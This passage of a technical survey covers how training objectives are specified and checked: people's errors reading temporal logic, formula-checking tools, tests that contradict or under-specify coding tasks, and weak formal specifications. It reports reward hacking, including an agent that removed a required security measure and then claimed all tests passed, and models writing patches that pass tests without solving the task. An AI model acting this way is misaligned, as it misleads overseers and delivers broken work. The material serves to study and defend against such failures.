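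*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers strict priorities, where any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. A single reward can't express this in general. If a delivery adds 1 to the reward and a breakage subtracts 1,000, one extra delivery is worth any risk of a breakage below 0.1%. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough. The system first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. Because safety always comes first, the best policy is to stand still if every route to the office carries some risk of a breakage.

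Replacing Markov reward with a more expressive kind of objective can create new problems. Abel and Ho list 11 ways of stating goals and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward, including average reward and temporal logic. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 and found that average reward and temporal logic cannot express some policy orderings that a Markov reward can. The most expressive options can need a separate reward for every possible transition, up to 46,656 in an office with 108 cells and four moves. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these options in general.

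A designer can also keep a single reward and accept that it captures only part of the requirement. In a single known environment with finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough penalty ranks the safest one first, though no penalty ranks all randomised policies correctly. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a system could lose in the worst case when a designer approximates several objectives with one reward. For modal requirements, they sketch, but haven't implemented, a learner that separately estimates how easily it could return to the start from each state and receives less reward where returning is hard.

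## Can people tell what a formal requirement says?

Somebody has to judge whether a temporal logic formula means what its author intended, and researchers often recommend such formulas by claiming that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim, found that none had tested it on people outside the research team, and then ran their own test.

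### Judging plans for capture the flag

Each of 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a starting position for a grid version of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited where the blue team could go and when. Blue wins by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red agents, which stand still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" and "invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose".

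Suppose a specification for this game reads

F flag ∧ F home ∧ G ¬red

or "reach the flag, be at home, and never run into red". Most readers will picture an agent that fetches the flag and comes back. But if the agent starts at home, it has already satisfied F home, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Writing F (flag ∧ F home) instead makes the agent go home after reaching the flag.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of their 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Safety reviewers who did the same would approve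 specifications that permit an accident.

The researchers presented the specifications in three formats: a raw formula, indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but scores varied a lot among the 13 most familiar. Those 13 were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

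It is unclear how far these results apply to professionals. Only thirteen experts took part, and the task was new to them. They had no model checker, didn't know how many faulty specifications to expect, and lost only a 67-cent bonus for each wrong answer. An engineer who knows the system and fears an accident might do much better. On the other hand, the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and "blue wins" is precise enough that a program could have checked the specifications against it. Real intentions are often vaguer and so harder to check.

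### Making people draw examples

In *STL*, a follow-up to this experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people search more thoroughly. They asked 55 participants to judge ten specifications each for a similar game as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw example runs before answering, either three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". One of these groups also got immediate feedback on whether each run satisfied the specification.

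The groups that drew runs scored 67% with feedback and 66% without, compared with 62% for a control group that drew none. The differences weren't significant, and drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten points.

The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew didn't satisfy the specification. When a specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that did satisfy it. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning runs, but three winning runs don't show that every run wins. One participant instead imagined a robot that wanted to get caught and asked whether the specification would stop it.

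### Which operators people misread

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the errors people make with LTL. The project began when two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
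|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and designers have to write formulas to formalise their requirements. The reading figures may also overstate understanding, because a participant can translate "red U green" as "red until green" without knowing exactly what U requires. Greenman and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas.

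The main errors carry over easily to the coffee robot. In the last row, X means "at the next step".

| Formula | Misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬decoration | Never step on a decoration | Don't be on a decoration at the first step |
| ¬office U coffee | Don't enter the office without coffee, but fetching coffee is optional | Stay out of the office until you have coffee, and do get coffee |
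| carrying U office | Carry the coffee to the office, and no longer be carrying it on arrival | Carry the coffee until you reach the office, where you may still be carrying it |
| G (coffee ⇒ bell) | Ring the bell one step after getting coffee | Ring the bell at the same step |
| F (bell ∧ X G ¬bell) | Ring the bell exactly once | Ring the bell at least once, and eventually stop |

The most common writing error was leaving out "always", as in the first row. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud treated "until" as if its second event might never happen. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the mistake in the last row, in a question about a light that should be on in exactly one state. A robot that rings the bell fifty times and then stops satisfies the formula in that row. The correct version is ¬bell U (bell ∧ X G ¬bell), which also rules out any earlier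 ring.

Some answers were wrong only because the English was ambiguous. "The blue light will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. Eighteen of the students' answers were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended.

The students all came from one course at one university, and none of them had to use the formulas in a real project. But the formulas were much shorter than most real specifications.

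### A speed requirement that every drive satisfies

A wrong formula can even fail to require anything. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements for a car. According to one requirement, at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed should go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. Let F≤30 mean "at some time within the next 30 seconds" and G≤20 mean "at all times during the next 20 seconds". A user with a background in formal logic wrote

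F≤30 (speed > 100 ⇒ G≤20 (speed > 100))

The outer brackets contain the whole implication, so the formula is true if the implication holds at any moment in the first 30 seconds. An implication holds whenever its "if" part is false. This leaves two cases:

1. The speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds. At that moment the "if" part is false, so the implication holds.
2. The speed is over 100 throughout the first 30 seconds. Then at the very start, the speed is over 100 and stays there for the next 20 seconds, so the implication holds at the start.

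Every drive falls under one of these cases, so every drive satisfies the formula, even if the car never leaves the garage. If a program faithfully translated the formula into a reward, all policies would have the same value, so leaving the car parked would be optimal.

The position of the brackets matters. If F≤30 covered only the "if" part, a car that started from rest and first exceeded 100 after 25 seconds would violate the formula. Neither version captures the requirement, which should be written as F≤30 G≤20 (speed > 100). A car already doing 120 at the start can satisfy even this formula, so if "goes over" means that the speed must rise from below 100, the formula needs another condition.

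### What automatic checks catch

A program can detect that the formula excludes nothing, without knowing what its author wanted. Several checks of this kind exist:

| Check | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can any run make the formula true? | G charger ∧ F ¬charger |
| Tautology | Can any run make it false? | The speed formula above |
| Redundancy | Do the other parts joined by "and" already imply this part? | G charger ∧ F charger |
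| Vacuity | Does the meaning stay the same if "false" replaces one of the conditions? | F≤10 (speed > 100 ∨ F≤10 (speed > 80)) |
| Conflict | Can one run satisfy all the requirements together? | "Settle at the charger for good" and "deliver infinitely often", if the charger isn't a delivery point |

One solver can perform all these checks because each can be rewritten as a satisfiability check. For example, a formula is a tautology if its negation is unsatisfiable, and A implies B if "A and not B" is unsatisfiable.

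The solver's input must also state how the facts are related. If the solver treats "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as independent, it can't detect that the condition "speed > 100" has no effect in the vacuity example. Dokhanchi and colleagues solve this by splitting the speeds into ranges that don't overlap. Similarly, the program finds the conflict about the charger only if the designer has stated that the robot can't deliver there.

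A vacuity check can catch mistakes that a satisfiability check misses. Some students in the LTL study wrote (G red) U ¬red, which means only that the light is off at the start. Any run that begins with the light off satisfies this formula, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. "Until" doesn't require its left side to hold if its right side is true at the first step, so a vacuity check would detect that the part before U adds nothing.

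The author still has to work out how to fix a reported fault. One requirement in the car study was that at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the speed should go over 100 within the next 10. A user wrote

G≤40 (speed > 100) ∧ G≤40 F≤10 (speed > 100)

The part after ∧ is correct on its own. The part before ∧ requires the speed to stay over 100 throughout the 40 seconds, which is too strict and already implies the part after it. The program therefore reports the correct part as redundant, and a user who deleted that part would keep the incorrect one.

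Dokhanchi and colleagues ran their checks on 87 formulas that people had written with a graphical tool. Five formulas were unsatisfiable or tautologies, nine had a redundant part and five were vacuous. The remaining 68 passed. Two of the vacuity checks took about 5 and 11 hours, but other faults took seconds or minutes to find.

### Why a wrong formula can pass

A formula can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because none of them compares it with the written requirement. The faulty bell formula passes because one ring followed by silence satisfies it, constant silence violates it, and each of its parts affects its meaning.

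*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL. Of its formulas, 86.2% passed checks that they were grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. At least two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks therefore had the wrong meaning.

Checking a formula against a model of the environment can reveal more. A designer who forgets "always" might write F delivery ∧ ¬decoration, which passes when checked alone. But with a map of the office, a program can detect that the second condition has no effect, because the robot never starts on a decoration. Recorded runs can help too. If a specification requires something to happen after each request and no recorded run contains a request, the runs satisfy the specification without testing it. The bell formula would still pass, because it rules out some of the robot's possible behaviour,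 though not all the behaviour its author wanted to exclude.

### Notation, training and machine translation

Better notation can prevent some errors. Electrum, a specification language, used "after" to mean "at the next step" and treated a space between two conditions as "and". Some students wrote "red after not red", as they would in English, and Electrum accepted it with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues suggested making such formulas a syntax error, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to do so.

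There is less evidence about training people to read formal requirements. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with another specification language, Z, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. They suggest that people practise looking for cases that break a rule, as auditors do. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) present a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when a temporal logic formula is true. They intend it to introduce players to the notation, and think players need other teaching to build firm knowledge.

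Designers can also have a program translate the requirements. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a translator trained on artificial pairs of English sentences and STL formulas, because real pairs were scarce. The translator worked well on sentence patterns covered in its training. General-purpose language models need no such training, but their formulas can be grammatical and still wrong. The same is true of the specifications they write for computer-checked proofs in Lean. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. In one error, its formula required an output immediately on entering a mode, although the original requirement allowed a delay.

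GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it no worked examples. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that newer models, given a few examples, are accurate enough to be useful in practice. They still made subtle errors, such as writing a formula that looked like a normal "if this, then that" rule but was true in the wrong situations. A requirement with many named facts could be easy to translate if its structure resembled that of LTL. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) similarly found, on 1,475 formulas, that models did worse when the formula needed a larger automaton or had more deeply nested operators, while the length of the English text had a less consistent effect.

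The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of the translations had the wrong meaning. It recommends breaking requirements into smaller parts or having the user resolve ambiguities interactively.

### Asking about the runs on which two formulas differ

A user can help to resolve an ambiguity without reading any formulas. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, developed a method in which the user only says whether particular runs are acceptable:

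1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels, and picks one of the shortest as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with another formula on the list and searches for a run that satisfies only one of them. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent and it discards the other one.
4. If it finds such a run, the user labels it, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label.
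5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't distinguish the guess from any remaining formula.

Suppose a robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The program's current guess requires only that a delivery comes at some point after each pickup. To test this guess, the program shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, delivery", which the guess allows. The user rejects the run, so the program discards the guess. In Roy and Huang's example, the program found the right formula after 16 labels with a hint that a delivery should follow each pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

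The same approach would expose the faulty bell formula, because the user would only have to say whether two rings followed by silence are acceptable. For the speed formula, the program could ask about a parked car. The program finds informative runs for the user, whereas people in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues had to think of them on their own.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, including seven for the office grid from the coffee example. When the program compared its guess with every remaining formula, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when the runs could be any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they had to be possible in a particular environment.

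When the program compared only three formulas at a time, it often stopped too early. In the office grid, it succeeded in 5 of 35 trials with the simplest search order. Across several search orders, testing on up to 300 random runs per formula exposed only 6 of the 105 resulting wrong formulas for the office. A deliberate search for disagreements therefore finds errors that a large random sample can miss.

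Human users haven't tried the method yet. The labels came from a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. One wrong label from a person would permanently eliminate the intended formula. People may also be unsure how to label some runs, such as one in which the coffee robot has no clean route and stands still. In that case, the author of the requirement would at least discover the ambiguity before training.

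The method also needs a limit on formula size, since the number of candidates grows quickly as formulas get longer. The largest targets in the main tests had seven symbols, and a search that allowed nine took over a minute and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The runs are also finite, so they can't capture requirements about endless behaviour. "Deliver infinitely often" and "from some point on, deliver at every step" are different requirements for a robot that never stops, but on a finite run both require only a delivery at the last step.

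## Coding tasks whose tests contradict their description

When designers train a language model to write code, the requirement is usually a task description in ordinary language, such as a bug report, rather than a formula in temporal logic. The model reads the description and the existing code, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader runs a test suite, which the model usually can't see, and typically gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

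Tests are easier to read than the formulas that people often misjudge, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Tests can fail to match a description, such as "Sort the list in descending order", in three ways.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | A test expects [1, 2, 3] for the list [2, 3, 1] | Only programs that break the description can earn it |
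| Too strict | A test calls a helper function that the description never mentions | Some correct programs don't earn it |
| Too weak | The only test expects [3, 2, 1] for the list [2, 3, 1] | Some wrong programs earn it |

The objective is optimality-preserving if at least one program passes the tests and every program that passes also meets the description. Contradictory and weak tests can't satisfy this condition. Strict tests can, although some programs that meet the description fail them and get no reward.

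A contradiction is especially harmful because a model that follows the description never earns the reward. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) show an agent that, when given an altered test, removed a security measure it had been instructed to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

### Proving that no program can satisfy both

SpecGuard screens a task before an agent starts work on it. It needs only the description, the code and the tests, so a designer could also use it to screen training tasks.

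One of its examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A function should write years with four digits, adding zeros in front where necessary, but an altered test expects "001" for the year 1. SpecGuard handles the task in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and explores the code, with the tests hidden. It writes the intended behaviour as a small program in the proof language Lean. For the year 1, this program returns "0001".
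2. The same model, in a separate role, translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. It records that a test formats the year 1 and expects "001".
3. In another role, the model writes a connector. For each test, this piece of code works out the matching input to the specification, runs the specification and compares the result with what the test expects. If no faithful comparison is possible, the connector has to report that.
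4. Lean checks a proof that the connector could compare every test and that the specification fails at least one.

The model writes the specification without seeing the tests because it might otherwise copy the mistake it is supposed to find.

The proof is meant to establish

¬∃f [Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)]

or "no program f meets both the specification and the tests". Lean doesn't have to search through programs to do this. The specification gives one output for each input, so a program that meets it must return "0001" for the year 1, while a program that passes the test must return "001". Comparing the two strings settles the question.

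This shortcut could cause problems when a description allows several answers. If the task is to return any two numbers that add up to 10, the specification might return 4 and 6. A test that expects 3 and 7 would then look like a contradiction, unless the model had written the specification to cover every acceptable pair.

### Results on altered tasks

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. They altered each task's tests to contradict its description. They also ran SpecGuard on the unaltered tasks to count false alarms. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task five times, with access to the code and the tests, and took the majority verdict.

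| Method | Conflicts detected | Detected with a Lean proof | Conflicts wrongly cleared | No verdict | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
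| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But it labeled all the remaining tasks sound, including those whose conflicts it missed. When SpecGuard missed a conflict, it usually gave no verdict, and a designer can send tasks without a verdict to a person or drop them.

Suppose a training set has 2,000 tasks, of which 100 are contradictory. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would flag 57 of the 100, along with 114 of the 1,900 sound tasks, so two out of three flags would be false. If the designer dropped both the flagged tasks and those without a verdict, this would remove about 92 of the contradictory tasks and roughly a quarter of the sound ones. Losing that many sound tasks may be acceptable if the training set has tasks to spare.

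Real mistakes seem to be harder to detect than deliberate alterations. Biyani and Dvijotham searched GitHub for reports of faulty tests and checked 22 of them by hand. SpecGuard flagged nine of these, eight with a proof. It cleared one and gave no verdict on the other twelve.

### Why most errors arose in the connector

Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 runs in which SpecGuard had wrongly cleared an altered task. They traced 69% of the errors to the connector, 20% to a wrong or overly narrow specification and 8% to the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checker, which only compared values that the other parts had produced.

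The connector's task is harder because the specification and the translated tests come from separate runs of the model and may describe the same behaviour in different terms. In the year example, the test builds a full date and formats it in a particular way, while the specification takes a single number, which the connector has to identify as 1. Other tests create several objects, change a setting and then inspect the result. If the connector uses the state before the change, the specification may appear to pass a test that it should fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard gave a wrong verdict in 27.4% of runs where the test depended on data stored in the repository, but in only 0.8% of runs where everything depended on explicit inputs.

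Giving SpecGuard both the original and the altered tests raised its detection rate by 17 to 25 percentage points, because comparing them showed which check had changed. Designers could also provide both versions when someone has edited a test and the project still has the old one.

In that easier setting, a variant that wrote the specification in Python and ran the tests against it detected 74.8% of the conflicts, while SpecGuard detected 73.9% with the same model. The proofs therefore don't seem to help find conflicts. They let others confirm the result without trusting the model's reasoning, but someone still has to check that the specification and the translated tests match the original task.

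An expert reviewed 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The eight weak or spurious proofs all came from Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One certificate was for a test that expected an error, although the description said the picture should be saved successfully. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" without checking what the test expected. The verdict was correct, but Lean would have accepted the same proof for any expected result.

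For 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't mention, so the description couldn't be used to determine whether the test was correct. One description was about stacking empty matrices, while the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. Multiplying the matrices shows that 8 is wrong, but the specification tracked only their shapes, so SpecGuard gave no verdict.

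SpecGuard also treats the description as correct. If the description is wrong, SpecGuard may flag a test that captures what people wanted.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that engineers had already screened for problems with their tests and descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, picked because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138.

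In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a tool include Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

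A program could satisfy both these tests and their descriptions if it happened to use the right name or fix all three problems, so no one could prove that the two contradict each other. But training on such tasks rewards lucky guesses and memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

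The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Three engineers had reviewed each task when OpenAI created the set, but they missed these faults. Later reviewers found them by examining the tasks that the model kept failing. Designers can do the same before training, since the method requires only an existing model. It won't help them find weak tests, which are more likely to be among the tasks that the model passes.

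OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The problems it identifies include overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests, and descriptions that mislead the model or contradict the tests. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

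### Tests that accept wrong programs

If a task's description is "Sort the list in descending order" and its only test expects [3, 2, 1] for the input [2, 3, 1], the description and the test are consistent. SpecGuard would be right to report no conflict, because a correct sorting program passes the test. However, a program that returns [3, 2, 1] for every list also passes.

Mutation testing can reveal this weakness. The designer runs deliberately wrong programs, called mutants, to see whether the tests reject them. Here are four mutants and three possible tests:

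| Mutant | [2, 3, 1] → [3, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1] | [5, 4, 5] → [5, 5, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns [3, 2, 1] | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reverses the list | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts in descending order but drops duplicates | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts in ascending order | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The test with [5, 4, 5] rejects all four mutants, but on its own it would accept a program that always returns [5, 5, 4]. Any fixed list of tests accepts a program that stores the expected answers. A better grader would draw new lists at random and check that each output is in descending order and contains the same elements as the input.

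Traditional tools create mutants through small edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Language models can write subtler ones. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model a problem's basic tests and has it write a program that passes them but fails a stronger, hidden set. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses mutants to train a model to write better tests, with a reward that depends on how many wrong variants of a patch each test rejects. In its worked example, a test that only checked whether the reported error had disappeared caught at most one of eight variants.

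In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. A language model then wrote subtly wrong patches, and three models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the reference fix, the change the project adopted. Finally, a model wrote new tests to reject the wrong patches that still passed.

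This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. Leading coding agents had written 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. Yu and colleagues explain that developers write tests like the original ones to confirm that one particular patch works, and don't try to exclude every wrong alternative.

Some of the rejected patches may not have been wrong. One task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The reference fix converts the password to text, but 25 patches didn't, and they failed a new test that used a number as the password. Yu and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue. The new test therefore enforces a property of the reference fix that the issue may not have required.

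### How often do tests accept a wrong patch?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A second model wrote short programs that ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

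| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks, counting only inputs that the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the rate on the same tests, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a test suite is sound. Running the patches beside the reference fix was also necessary, because when Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 31% of its passing "wrong" patches were the reference fix itself.

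Rajan also examined data used to train a coding agent. The developers had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference code, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference in a case that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model reviewed them and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. The figure is 10.5% if it includes every patch that either of two reviews classified as wrong. No person labelled these cases. In a second training set, the first review classified 5.4% as wrong.

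In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained agent's patch followed the description more closely than the reference fix did. Stricter tests based on the reference fix would penalise those patches for meeting the requirement better.

It is less clear how much weak tests harm training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how far several faulty graders departed from an exact one, then trained a small model with each. One grader that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and another did more damage. But Rajan cites an experiment on basic programming problems in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. The effect may depend on how easily the model finds wrong answers that the grader accepts.

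### Repairing the tests

Language models can write new tests to reject a wrong patch, but the tests need checking too. In one of Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 such tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some contained simple errors, such as a wrong import path, and one checked for the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. A model also judged whether each test would reject its target patch, but 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong.

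The solution is to keep a test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan found 324 wrong patches in the first training set and got such a test for 290 of them. Each test excludes a known mistake, but patches with other mistakes may still pass. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing it, and Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

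The same approach works for graders that score results instead of code. Rajan took correct results for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. Language models had attacked the graders earlier but fooled none of these five; the models looked for shortcuts and missed overly generous tolerances. Four of the five were simple to fix. The fifth accepted a map whose values were 34% too high, and an expert would have to decide how much error the task should allow. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) likewise recommends fuzzing graders, which means running them on many varied inputs to find faults before training.

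### Formal specifications as graders

A formal specification can replace the tests. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program can earn a reward if the verifier proves that it meets the specification for every permitted input. A program then can't pass by storing the answers for a few tested inputs, but the specification can be too weak, as with the specification "true", which every program meets.

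*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows how misleading rewards can be. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training, but the score included partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. One task was to pack cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 earned the full reward.

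After this discovery, a language model rated a broader set of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for whether it gave away the solution. Of these, 1,149 passed the filter. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The task sources and the output format had also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from loose specifications.

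This filter doesn't require a trained policy, so a designer could apply it before the first training run. An even simpler check is to submit a program that always returns the same constant as the solution to each task. If the verifier accepts it for a task whose description requires a calculation, the specification is too weak.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a specification's weakness more finely, using a method similar to mutation testing. They run a correct program on some inputs, change the outputs and count how many of the resulting wrong input-output pairs the specification rejects. One example program finds the largest number in a list, or returns −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification for it might cover only non-empty lists and require the result to be at least as large as every element.

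| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Does the specification reject the wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | No |
| [] | −1 | 99 | No |

The specification scores 1 out of 4. Requiring the result to be an element of the list would raise the score to 3, and covering the empty list would raise it to 4.

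Published specifications can accept wrong outputs. One in an existing dataset, for a program that searches for an item by name, rejected two of eight wrong outputs. It requires a matching item to exist whenever the program reports "found" but places no condition on "not found", so a program that always reports "not found" would meet it.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which the two numbers in each pair must have no common factor greater than 1. A model's specification checked only that they weren't both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. For another task, a model wrote a complicated specification that rejected correct solutions.

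A model trained to write specifications may learn to write empty ones that always pass, so Huang and colleagues give no reward for trivial specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) also uses a judge to detect specifications that give an algorithm for computing the answer instead of stating the condition a correct answer must meet. Such a specification can contain the same mistake as the program, and the proof then shows only that the program matches the specification.

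The wrong-output check by Huang and colleagues takes the existing program's outputs as correct, so a specification scores highest by describing exactly what that program does, including its bugs. To test a specification against the written requirement, someone has to work out the correct outputs from the description.

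## When the objective that runs is not the one reviewed

Even after a reviewer approves a reward function, a set of tests and a discount factor, the training code can compute something else. OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which the intended objective was clear but the code implemented it incorrectly.

### A flipped sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the best one. From these choices, a second model, the reward model, learned to score continuations. GPT-2 then trained on the reward

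R = r − βk

where r is the reward model's score and k is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model in training gives the continuation divided by the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it. The second term, known as the KL penalty, keeps the model close to natural language. When the researchers left it out of one experiment, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

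During the project, a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but here the bug reversed the KL penalty as well. They don't print the faulty code. Their description makes sense if the bug negated the whole reward and also the penalty inside it, which gives

−(r + βk) = −r − βk

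The two errors cancel for the penalty, so only the score r is reversed. Some invented numbers, with β = 0.1, show the difference:

| Continuation | r | k | Intended reward | Whole reward negated | Penalty also flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

Gibberish scores highest with one error, but with both, the highest score goes to fluent text that the labellers would hate. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent.

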